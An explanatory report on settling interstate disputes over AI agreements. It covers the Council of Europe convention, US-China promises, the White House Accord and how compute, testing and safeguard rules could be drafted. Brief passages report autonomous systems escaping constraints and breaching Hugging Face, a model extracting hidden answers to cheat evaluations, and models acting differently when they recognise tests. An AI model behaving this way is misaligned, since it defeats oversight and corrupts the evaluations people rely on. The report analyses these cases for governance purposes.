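# Dispute settlement for compliance with international AI agreements: what arbitration can and cannot resolve

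## The AI agreements that exist and the ways states settle disputes

Dispute settlement is the branch of international law that governs what happens when one state accuses another of breaking a rule and the other denies it. No court has automatic power over states, so they choose a procedure, either in advance through a treaty or after a particular dispute arises. Some procedures are meetings of diplomats, while others end in a ruling that binds both sides. Arbitration produces a binding ruling on a single case, made by judges whom the parties choose or who are appointed under rules the parties accepted earlier.

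Governments have begun to discuss common rules for advanced AI, and once such rules exist, states will accuse each other of breaking them. One state may suspect that another let a company train a very large model in secret, or release one without the tests it had promised. Someone would then have to decide whether the accusation is true. No tribunal (a body that decides disputes by law, either a panel of arbitrators or a standing court) appears to have ruled on such a case, partly because states have so far agreed on very little that a tribunal could apply.

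### Binding rules, political promises and consent

A treaty is an agreement between states under international law, and its parties must perform it in good faith. If one party breaks it, the others have a legal claim and may demand that it stop the breach and repair the damage. Breaking a political promise, such as one made in a summit communiqué, can embarrass a government but gives nobody a legal claim.

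A document is legally binding if the states meant to bind themselves, whatever its title. Judges infer that intent from the text and the circumstances. In 1994 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, held that the signed minutes of a meeting of three Gulf foreign ministers bound Qatar and Bahrain, although Bahrain's minister had objected that he thought they were a record of a political understanding.

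A state usually consents to be bound by a treaty when it ratifies it, not when it signs. Ratification is a formal act that in many countries needs a vote in parliament. The treaty must also enter into force, usually after a set number of ratifications. Until then, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a signatory only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

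A treaty can be binding and in force without giving any tribunal jurisdiction, the legal power to decide a case. Between states, jurisdiction rests on consent, which they can give in a clause of the treaty, in a general declaration accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, or in a special agreement once a dispute has arisen. The timing of consent probably matters more than its form. Before any dispute, a state may expect to be the complainant (the state that alleges a breach) about as often as the respondent (the state that must answer), so it has some reason to want a tribunal. Once accused, it knows it is the respondent and can refuse to consent.

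Article 33 of the United Nations Charter lists peaceful ways for states to settle disputes, from negotiation to judicial settlement, and leaves the choice to them. Later treaties added compliance bodies, which are political or technical organs that examine whether the parties keep the agreement.

| Step | Who acts | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation or negotiation | The two states alone | A deal, or a record that talks failed |
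| Enquiry | Neutral investigators | Findings of fact, usually without binding force |
| Mediation or conciliation | A third party that carries messages or proposes terms | A proposal that either side may refuse |
| Compliance body | An organ of the treaty, often made up of other parties or experts | Findings and recommendations, in some treaties a loss of rights |
| Arbitration | Judges for one case | A binding award |
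| Court | A standing bench of judges | A binding judgment |

States need not go through every step of dispute settlement. Many treaties require consultation and make the later steps optional. Others let a complainant go straight to arbitration if talks fail.

Enquiry is separate from the binding steps because finding facts is a different task from deciding law. An inspector may report that a data centre drew 80 megawatts for three months, but whether the owner broke a treaty depends on what the treaty prohibits, whom it binds and what exceptions it allows. Collecting and checking such evidence is called verification, and an agreement can have good verification without a tribunal. A tribunal has more difficulty without verification, because it must rely on whatever the parties choose to show it, and in an AI case the respondent's developer would hold most of the records.

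### The Council of Europe convention

The closest thing to a general AI treaty is a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. By its second anniversary, the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Canada and Japan, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). Only one of them, the European Union, has ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). A few digital trade agreements also touch on AI, and researchers have drafted stricter AI treaties that no state has adopted.

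The European Union's ratification is not enough to bring the treaty into force. Article 30 requires five signatories to ratify, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe (Council of Europe, 2024). The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the five. The Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, still listed only that ratification in late October 2026 and gave no date of entry into force. No report of another has surfaced since. Fifteen of the signatories are member states, enough to meet both requirements, so what is lacking is will or parliamentary time.

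The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, which begins with the fifth ratification. If the four missing ratifications all arrived on 15 December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027. Pages that describe it as already in force are therefore wrong. The mistake is easy to make because the Council of Europe calls the European Union the "first Party", and the Vienna Convention defines a party as a state for which the treaty is in force.

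The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls this "expressive hard law", a term that Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) discusses for Hungarian readers. The instrument is a treaty in form, but for now governments use it mainly to signal support. Signing gives them some reputational benefit and does not yet require much change at home.

If the ratifications came, disputes would fall under Article 29, which requires the parties to try to settle them by negotiation or "any other peaceful means of their choice". The article mentions one such means, the Conference of the Parties, which is the assembly of states that have joined. It does not mention a tribunal. The parties need not reach a settlement, and they must agree on the means they use. Norway and Switzerland, for example, could arbitrate a dispute under the convention if both wanted to. But if one of them refused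 arbitration and kept negotiating in good faith, it would be complying with Article 29, and the other would have no further recourse under the treaty.

The Conference offers a little more than bilateral talks. Under Article 23 it may facilitate a friendly settlement and make specific recommendations on how to interpret and apply the convention. Portfolio points out that it is not a court and has no power to impose sanctions. A single complainant cannot force it to meet. The Secretary General convenes it when necessary, and is required to do so only at the request of a majority of the parties or of the Committee of Ministers, in which the member governments sit. It would also start slowly, since the parties have twelve months from entry into force to adopt rules of procedure by consensus, and each party has two years after joining to deliver its first report.

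The convention's limited scope is a larger obstacle for AI safety than its lack of a tribunal. Article 3 excludes national defence. Parties also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The article also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

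That last exclusion covers most of what a safety agreement would be meant to govern. A developer trains a model before anyone can use it, so a secret training run would normally fall outside the convention. The exception for testing leaves some room for argument. In July 2026 autonomous systems of the American developer OpenAI escaped their constraints and breached Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models (The Korea Times, *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate*, 2026). A complainant could argue that work that harms outsiders in this way, even before a release, affects the rights the convention protects. It would still have to show how a computer intrusion is connected to human rights, democracy or the rule of law, which is not obvious. The parties' softer duty under Article 25 to exchange information "as appropriate" does extend to risks that arise in research.

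The duties for private companies vary from state to state because each party declares how it will deal with them. Norway has undertaken to apply the convention's principles to private actors, and the European Union will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine opted for "other appropriate measures", according to the declarations on Overheid.nl. A complaint about a developer's conduct would therefore rest on a different commitment depending on where the developer is based.

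The convention binds neither of the two states that matter most for the largest models. The United States has signed but not ratified it. China has not signed, and because it took no part in drafting the text, it could join only by invitation, after the convention enters into force and with the parties' unanimous consent.

### What Washington and Beijing have promised each other

The promises between the United States and China are looser. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI at their summit in May 2026, and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first on AI under the Trump administration. After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced in a fact sheet that the governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to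 "artificial intelligence") on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and would open a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to tell the other.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This expresses an official's hope, but it sets no date, test or minimum that either government could fail to meet.

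The commitment reported from the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November sounds firmer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent telling the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. His reported remarks on AI do not mention military decisions. The American broadcaster VOA reports that no written statement after the talks contained the agreement.

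An unwritten commitment can still bind a state. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held Norway to an oral assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat. But the judges could read the minister's own written record of what he had said. A tribunal considering the Shenzhen understanding would have two governments' differing summaries of a conversation, and would first have to determine whether the presidents had agreed on anything definite.

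A tribunal would never get that far, because it would lack jurisdiction. Neither state has a standing declaration accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and none of the public accounts of the dialogue mentions a tribunal. Consent after a dispute arises also looks unlikely. VOA reports that Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

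The incident channel belongs with consultation on the lowest rung of the ladder. If an AI system causes damage across a border and the injured state suspects an attack, a call within the hour may do more good than an arbitral award two years later. But a government can ignore the call, or answer it falsely, without breaking any stated rule.

By early December 2026 there had been little public activity in the dialogue. The Board of Trade that the same two governments set up held its first meeting on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, but no comparable session on AI is publicly known. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, which Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) dates to 14 and 15 December. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* reports that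 the American hosts have built the agenda around deregulation, energy and innovation, with AI included under innovation. The meeting is unlikely to produce a binding safety rule.

### The White House Accord

The most detailed AI safety promises of the autumn came from companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page accord that sets out four layers of control and adds no regulatory requirement.

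Each company commits to monitoring its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to ensuring that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. A committee of the board of directors receives the reports and ensures that any problems are fixed.

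The document uses the language of a compliance system but lacks the provisions needed to establish a breach. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes that it creates no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. Two auditors could therefore judge the same safeguard differently and both stay within the document's terms. The companies are to meet and work out standards later. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, Trump told reporters that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", which falls well short of a body with defined powers.

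Trump described the commitment as morally binding but not legally enforceable, The Korea Times reports. The text leaves open the possibility that lawmakers may one day turn the four steps into law.

The accord has a more basic defect as a basis for disputes between states, because no second state is a party to it. If one of the six companies dropped its audits, China or France could complain in public but could not claim that the United States had broken a promise to them. States and companies sometimes arbitrate against each other, for example under investment contracts, but only where they have agreed to do so, and no report of the accord mentions an arbitration clause. A broken pledge might still violate domestic law. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and a safety promise that a company never meant to keep could perhaps count as deception.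 But the agency would be applying American law on its own initiative, and a foreign government would have no part in the case.

### An invented dispute between two states

Because none of these instruments would carry a complaint about a training run to a tribunal, the problems of such a case are easier to see in an invented one. States A and B, both invented, conclude a treaty, ratify it and bring it into force. Each makes three promises:

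1. to notify the other 30 days before any training run above 10^26 FLOP begins on its territory;
2. to see that every model from such a run goes through agreed evaluations before release;
3. to keep "safeguards appropriate to the risk".

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it, and is a rough measure of the model's scale.

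Developer D, in state B, owns a data centre with 50,000 AI chips. A's analysts conclude from satellite images and estimates of electricity use that the site ran at full load for 90 days, from 1 March to 29 May. Notice of a large run would have been due by 30 January, and B sent none. D has since announced a new model for release on 1 September, and A has seen no evaluation results.

To turn a busy data centre into a breach of the first promise, A has to estimate the compute. Each chip in the example can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, and 90 days contain about 7.8 million seconds. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so only a fraction of that maximum, the utilisation u, goes into training:

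training compute = 50,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million × u ≈ 3.9 × 10^26 × u

A assumes a utilisation of 40 per cent and calculates about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the threshold. At 25 per cent, the same chips over the same 90 days would yield about 0.97 × 10^26 FLOP, and D would have had nothing to declare. The total would reach the threshold at roughly 26 per cent. Satellites cannot measure utilisation. D's own logs would show it, but D does not want to give them to a foreign government.

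B also denies the breach on the ground that D carried out two separate training runs, each below 10^26 operations, and used the remaining capacity to serve customers. How many operations D performed, and on which models, are questions of fact. Whether two runs count as one if the second starts from the model that the first produced is a question of law, and the treaty's wording may not settle it. The third promise raises both kinds of question, because a tribunal would have to find out what safeguards D had and then decide what "appropriate" required of them.

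A can ask B for consultations immediately. If B replies that there is nothing to discuss, A has no further step under the three promises. To go further, A needs either a fourth clause, in which both states accepted a tribunal or compliance body before the dispute arose, or B's consent now, when the release of D's model is already scheduled.

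## Writing a safety standard that a panel can apply

Suppose A and B had written the missing clause, and their dispute now goes to a panel, the three or five people who decide a single case under a trade agreement. The panel has to apply the promises A and B made, and it may not replace the figure of 10^26 or the words "appropriate to the risk" with better ones. How much of the dispute it can settle therefore depends largely on how the two governments drafted those promises long before the case began.

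AI safety rules take roughly four forms, and a real treaty would probably combine them.

| Kind of rule | What a panel must find | How a party can keep the form and defeat the purpose | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | A quantity, and what belongs in it | Split the work, or move it into categories that do not count | Fast, as smaller training runs produce equally capable models |
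| Duty to notify, test or report | Whether the act took place, on time and in full | Send an empty notice or run a weak test | Slowly, apart from the number that triggers it |
| Test result | A score under an agreed set-up | Choose settings that lower the score, or test a different model | Very fast, sometimes within months |
| Open standard | What safeguards existed, and whether they were good enough | Write policies that nobody follows | Slowly in its wording, though its meaning shifts with practice |

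### Limits expressed as a number

One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The draft limits the number of operations used in training because operations are easier to define and measure than abilities. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

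They also argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over qualitative language, and they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The cap was clear, but the two governments still disagreed about whether particular tests had exceeded it. Each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves, and in the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of likely breaches, which the Soviet Union denied. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better ways to measure the explosions.

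A limit on training compute has the same weakness. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines on the compute thresholds of the EU's AI Act, applies the same formula as A did to D's site, multiplying chips, peak speed, utilisation and time. A larger site than D's would not necessarily make the case clearer. Take a second invented data centre, with 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and three things its owner might have done with it over 90 days:

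- train for all 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation: 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP;
- train for 40 days at 20 per cent and serve customers for the other 50: 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.20 × 3.46 million seconds ≈ 0.7 × 10^26 FLOP;
- serve customers throughout: no training compute at all.

Only the 90-day run exceeds 10^26 FLOP. From a satellite, each case could look like a large building that draws a lot of power for three months. Low utilisation could hardly keep a full 90 days of training below the threshold, since the total would cross it at about 13 per cent utilisation. The parties would instead dispute how many days the chips spent on training, which outside observation cannot settle either.

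Even a developer with complete access to its own machines has to estimate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI models, puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30 to 50 per cent, so A's assumption of 40 per cent was reasonable. But utilisation varies with the kind of training. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies the Commission's method and lists 85.0 ± 1.2 per cent for one stage and 35.0 ± 16.5 per cent for another. It took these values from its small model and used them to estimate the large one. If D's 90 days had resembled the second stage, the total could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

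The gap between 85 per cent and Epoch AI's range also suggests that people may use "utilisation" to mean different things. A chip can be busy 85 per cent of the time and still perform less than half the operations it theoretically could, so a treaty that relies on the formula has to define the term.

A lower threshold makes a breach easier to prove. At 10^24 FLOP, D's site would exceed the threshold at a utilisation of about 0.26 per cent, so nobody would argue about utilisation, and A would only have to show that the chips had trained something for most of the period. But a limit that low would also catch many ordinary models. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

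Proposals differ on where the line should be. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found treaty proposals with thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. EU law imposes extra duties above 10^25, and President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. The highest of these figures is 100,000 times the lowest. The MIRI drafters concede that nobody knows at what scale training produces particularly dangerous abilities.

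Any compute threshold the parties pick will also become less meaningful over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the size of a training run a proxy for danger that is unlikely to remain sufficient, partly because more of the risk will come from what developers do with a model after its initial training. Thresholds can change even during drafting. The European Commission's 2025 working paper proposed 10^22 FLOP as a marker of a general-purpose model, and the final guidelines that July raised it to 10^23, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

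### What counts towards the total

A treaty that mentions only "training" leaves a panel to decide which of several activities to count. In pre-training, a developer uses a great deal of data and compute to set the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Post-training then refines the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two common methods: fine-tuning on specific datasets, and reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones. Developers also use synthetic data, which other models or simulations generate.

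The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Its guidelines also set rules for particular cases, but most of these rules leave a possible loophole.

| Activity | The Commission's answer | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count it | Describe the work as evaluation |
| Generating synthetic data | Count it, including samples the developer discards, unless the data are publicly accessible | Publish the data before training on them |
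| Merging models, or starting from an existing one | Count the compute behind the earlier weights | Conceal where the weights came from |
| Distillation, in which a new model learns from a "parent" model | Leave out the parent's own training | Train the parent where no treaty applies |
| Exploratory experiments | Leave them out if only the human researchers learn from them | Describe useful training as an experiment |

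The rule on existing weights would decide much of the case against B. If D's two training runs used 0.7 × 10^26 and 0.6 × 10^26 operations, and the second started from the model the first produced, the Commission's method gives a total of 1.3 × 10^26. The invented treaty has no such rule, so B can reasonably argue that "any training run" means each run separately.

The MIRI draft deals with split runs differently, through a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. The definition covers any training after a model's pre-training, but according to the commentary, the limit is meant for models that existed before the agreement. A new model might use 5 × 10^23 FLOP in pre-training and 2 × 10^23 in reinforcement learning. The total would stay below the threshold for the general ban, but the second stage would exceed the post-training limit. A panel would probably apply the definition as written,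 though the respondent could cite the commentary in its defense. The definitions also leave unclear whether ten post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each would be counted separately or together.

Another difficulty arises when one company modifies another's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under EU rules, the modifier takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one developer trains a model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations and a second adds 0.2 × 10^26. The finished model exceeds 10^26, but neither company did a training run that large, and the second used well below a third of the original compute.

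Accounting methods also differ in how they treat research done before the final run. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all of a project's compute, except for activities that serve only to reduce risks to society. This would close the loophole for experiments, but the exception would require someone to judge a developer's motives, since much training makes a model both safer and more useful.

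The standard also has to define how to count an operation, because chips can calculate with more or less precise numbers, and many run 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, as does the Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, which reflects the views of large developers. The MIRI draft uses either the raw count or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones, then 0.6 × 10^26 operations in 32-bit format would be under a limit of 10^26 by the Commission's count but over it by MIRI's. Precision also affects A's estimate of 1.6 × 10^26, which would double if D trained in 8-bit format at twice the assumed speed.

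Finally, the parties have to decide how exact an estimate must be. The Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent either way, so if an estimate falls between about 0.77 and 1.43 × 10^26, the true total could be above or below 10^26. If a treaty sets a threshold but no margin of error, the parties could dispute every case in that range.

### Duties to notify, test and report

The easiest question for a panel to decide is whether a notice arrived. A knows that it received none before 1 March, and it need not prove that D's model was dangerous or that anyone suffered harm. If the treaty lists what a notice must contain, the panel can compare the notice with the list.

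Such duties already exist in domestic and European law. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of expecting it to, and must supply their compute estimate and method, PPC Land reports. The MIRI draft is stricter. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP starts, the state must report it with all the training code and data and an estimate of the total compute, and inspectors representing the United States and China must approve the run in writing. Requiring approval is simpler to enforce than requiring only notice, because a run without a signed approval is itself a breach. But it also gives each of those governments a veto over the other's research, which may be more than either would accept.

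A party can satisfy a bare duty to notify while telling the other side very little. B could send one line reading "training may take place this year", or file hundreds of notices for runs that never happen. D could also plan a run of 0.9 × 10^26 operations and extend it in the tenth week. B could then say that, under the existing wording, no large run was planned 30 days before the start. The EU's phrase "expected to meet" helps because the duty can arise mid-run, but applying it requires evidence of what D's engineers expected.

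The notice in the invented treaty also depends on the compute threshold, so A must prove the size of the run before it can complain that notice was not given. One remedy is a separate trigger based on hardware. The MIRI draft would require states to declare every facility with a cluster larger than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips common in AI data centres) or their equivalent. Inspectors can count chips without knowing what they calculated. However, a hardware trigger would also cover many data centres that only serve customers, and their owners would have to file reports of little use.

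Scholefield and colleagues build their proposed treaty around audits. Above a compute threshold, public AI safety institutes would test models during development, and accredited private firms could audit a developer's information security and risk management. The institutes would choose the threshold and could revise it. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state would have to ensure that development of the model paused.

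A panel can establish that an audit took place more easily than it can judge the audit's quality. An auditor can spend an afternoon testing the model with easy questions and then sign the form. Trust between the two states is also a problem, because A could depend on B's safety institute for evidence against B. Scholefield and colleagues expect that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own jurisdiction, and that other countries would have to recognise its results.

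### Limits based on a test result

A ban on releasing models with a particular dangerous ability serves the purpose of a safety treaty more directly than a ban on large computations. But applying the ban requires a test for that ability, and a test score means little until the parties have agreed on how to run the test.

METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR estimates a model's "50 per cent time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon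 depended on how METR treated such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. If a treaty prohibited the release of models with a time horizon above 50 hours without specifying how to score them, releasing GPT-5.6 Sol would comply under METR's usual rule and violate the treaty under the other two. The panel would have to choose a scoring rule after the fact, and that choice would decide the case. Neither extreme is obviously right for a safety standard. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task, but the drafters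 of a safety treaty might well want to limit the ability to find and exploit hidden weaknesses.

The software around a model can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must work out. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, ran GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, with two harnesses, the programs that pass each game to the model and manage its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. Changing only the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model deliberates, moved the score on the standard harness between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent.

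Both of the best scores are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the other to see what a model can do with tools its developer designed for it. People easily confuse the two kinds of score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent on the standard harness. A safety limit should probably use the set-up that gives the highest score, because a determined user will look for it.

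Developers normally want high scores. In July OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about GPT-5.6 Sol. Under a treaty that blocks the release of any model above a certain score, the same developer would have a reason to leave those settings off. It could also submit a weaker version for testing and release another. Scher and Thiergart list among the main difficulties confirming that the evaluators have the right model. The technical methods for doing this without exposing the model's weights are still immature.

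A model may behave differently when it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the evaluation environment, and it worries that a future model with fewer visible faults may have learned to evade detection. This shows that the model was aware of the setting, but not that it behaved better because of it. Earlier experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, came closer to showing such an effect. They reported in 2025 that models took fewer covert actions when they recognised a situation as a test. A clean result may therefore show only how a model behaves when tested. Testers can add tasks that resemble ordinary use and examine records of real use, but treaty drafters cannot assume that either solves the problem.

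For these reasons, it is better to use a test to trigger further duties than to certify that a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that cannot do a dangerous task is likely to be safe in that respect, but one that succeeds in the test is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may be able to answer questions about biology without being able to help an amateur make a weapon. The UK's AI Security Institute has also said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

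Tests also become outdated quickly. On ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, and within months Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Once most new models score close to the maximum, the test no longer distinguishes between them. If a treaty names that test in its main text, either every model will break the rule or none will.

### Open standards

A developer cannot avoid a duty to keep "safeguards appropriate to the risk" by staying just below a threshold. The duty also covers dangers that the drafters did not foresee, and it can become stricter without an amendment as better safeguards appear.

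The drawback is uncertainty, because the promise does not define adequacy. Even after a panel had established who could copy the model's weights and how D's staff monitored its use, it would need a standard for judging whether those measures were adequate. If the panel invented one, B would accuse it of making law, but if it accepted whatever B considered appropriate, the promise would hardly bind B. How closely the panel should re-examine such technical decisions, and what help it can take from experts, are questions for its procedure, but the drafters can make them easier or harder to answer.

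The audit-based treaty has the same gap at its most important point. The safety institutes must be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but reasonable experts may disagree about what evidence is convincing. Nuclear regulators have set more precise standards in some areas. Scholefield and colleagues mention the American goal that damage to a reactor's core should occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can estimate that figure from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but there is no comparably accepted method for estimating the chance that people lose control of an AI model.

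The EU's approach to codes of practice offers a compromise, in which the broad duty remains but most disputes are about a more concrete document. A developer that follows a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Other developers must show that their own measures are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point. Developers may treat the code as a checklist and ignore a risk that it omits, so a complainant should be able to prove that following the code was not enough.

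### A redraft of the three promises

The following invented wording shows how A and B might have drafted their duties. The numbers are illustrative, and negotiators would have to test them against real data centres.

On notice:

1. Each party shall notify the other at least 30 days before any training on its territory that the developer expects to bring a model's cumulative training compute above 10^26 operations, after adding 30 per cent to its estimate. If that expectation arises later, the party shall notify within three days and before the total passes the threshold.
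2. Cumulative training compute means all operations, in any numerical format, that update the model's parameters, trained any weights from which it starts or which it incorporates, or generate non-public data for its training, including discarded data. It includes the training of a parent model that neither party has notified.
3. The notice shall name the developer, the site, the number and type of chips, the dates, any earlier model used and the method of estimation.
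4. If the chips at one site could together perform more than 2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at peak speed, the party shall declare every 90 days how many chip-hours went to training and for which models.

Under these terms, notice is due once the estimate reaches about 0.77 × 10^26 operations. For D's site over the same 90 days, this lowers the critical utilisation from 26 to roughly 20 per cent, so showing that D's chips ran at 25 per cent would no longer be a defence for B. The two linked runs would count as one. The fourth paragraph helps A most, because it depends on the number of chips and their speed. D's site had a capacity of 3.9 × 10^26 operations, so B would have owed a declaration even if D had trained nothing. A smaller site that trains for a year would fall outside this paragraph but would still need to give notice of a large run. The rule on parent models will produce some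 unnecessary notices about small models that learned from large foreign ones.

On evaluation:

1. Before a party permits the release of a model that required notice, testers accepted by both parties shall evaluate the exact version intended for release, using the tasks, prompts, tools and scoring rules in Annex 1.
2. The testers shall use the Annex 1 set-up and the strongest set-up available to the developer. The higher score counts.
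3. The testers shall report results with cheating attempts counted as failures, as successes and not at all. If these fall on different sides of a limit, release shall wait until the testers have repaired and repeated the affected tasks.
4. A score above a limit requires the additional safeguards in Annex 2. A score below it does not prove that the model is safe.

These paragraphs leave the panel with questions it can answer from the record, such as whether the testers used the agreed prompts. The paragraphs would also slow releases, and a respondent will complain if repairing a task takes months. The parties could set a deadline for repairs, but they would then have to choose which score applies if a repair is not finished in time.

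On safeguards:

1. Each party shall ensure that developers of such models keep safeguards appropriate to the risk, in view of test results, known incidents and the measures that comparable developers use.
2. A developer that follows Annex 2 is presumed to comply. The complaining party may rebut this by showing a serious risk that Annex 2 does not address.
3. A developer that departs from Annex 2 must show that its own measures protect at least as well.

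Changing the numbers, tests and safeguards requires a faster procedure than a new ratification. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals to review compute thresholds once a year, and others to review them as often as every couple of months. The MIRI draft allows the head of its technical body to change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council, where the United States and China each hold a veto, approves it. A and B could adopt the same procedure and let a joint technical committee revise the annexes every six months.

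Requiring both states to agree protects each from surprise, but it also favours whichever state benefits from an outdated number, because that state can refuse any change. The parties can reverse that advantage with a default, for example that the compute threshold falls by half each year unless both decide otherwise. They should also specify which version applies. For notice, it should be the threshold in force when the duty to notify arises, and for release, the tests in force when the testers begin. Otherwise B could have to answer for a run that was lawful when D started it.

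## Deciding who answers for a developer's conduct

Developer D has not signed any of A and B's promises or consented to any tribunal, so a complaint about D's data centre normally names state B. The statute of the International Court of Justice allows only states to be parties to a case.

B cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking the agreement. Even if its constitution leaves the regulation of data centres to the provinces, or no statute lets its ministers enter D's premises, B still owes A what it promised.

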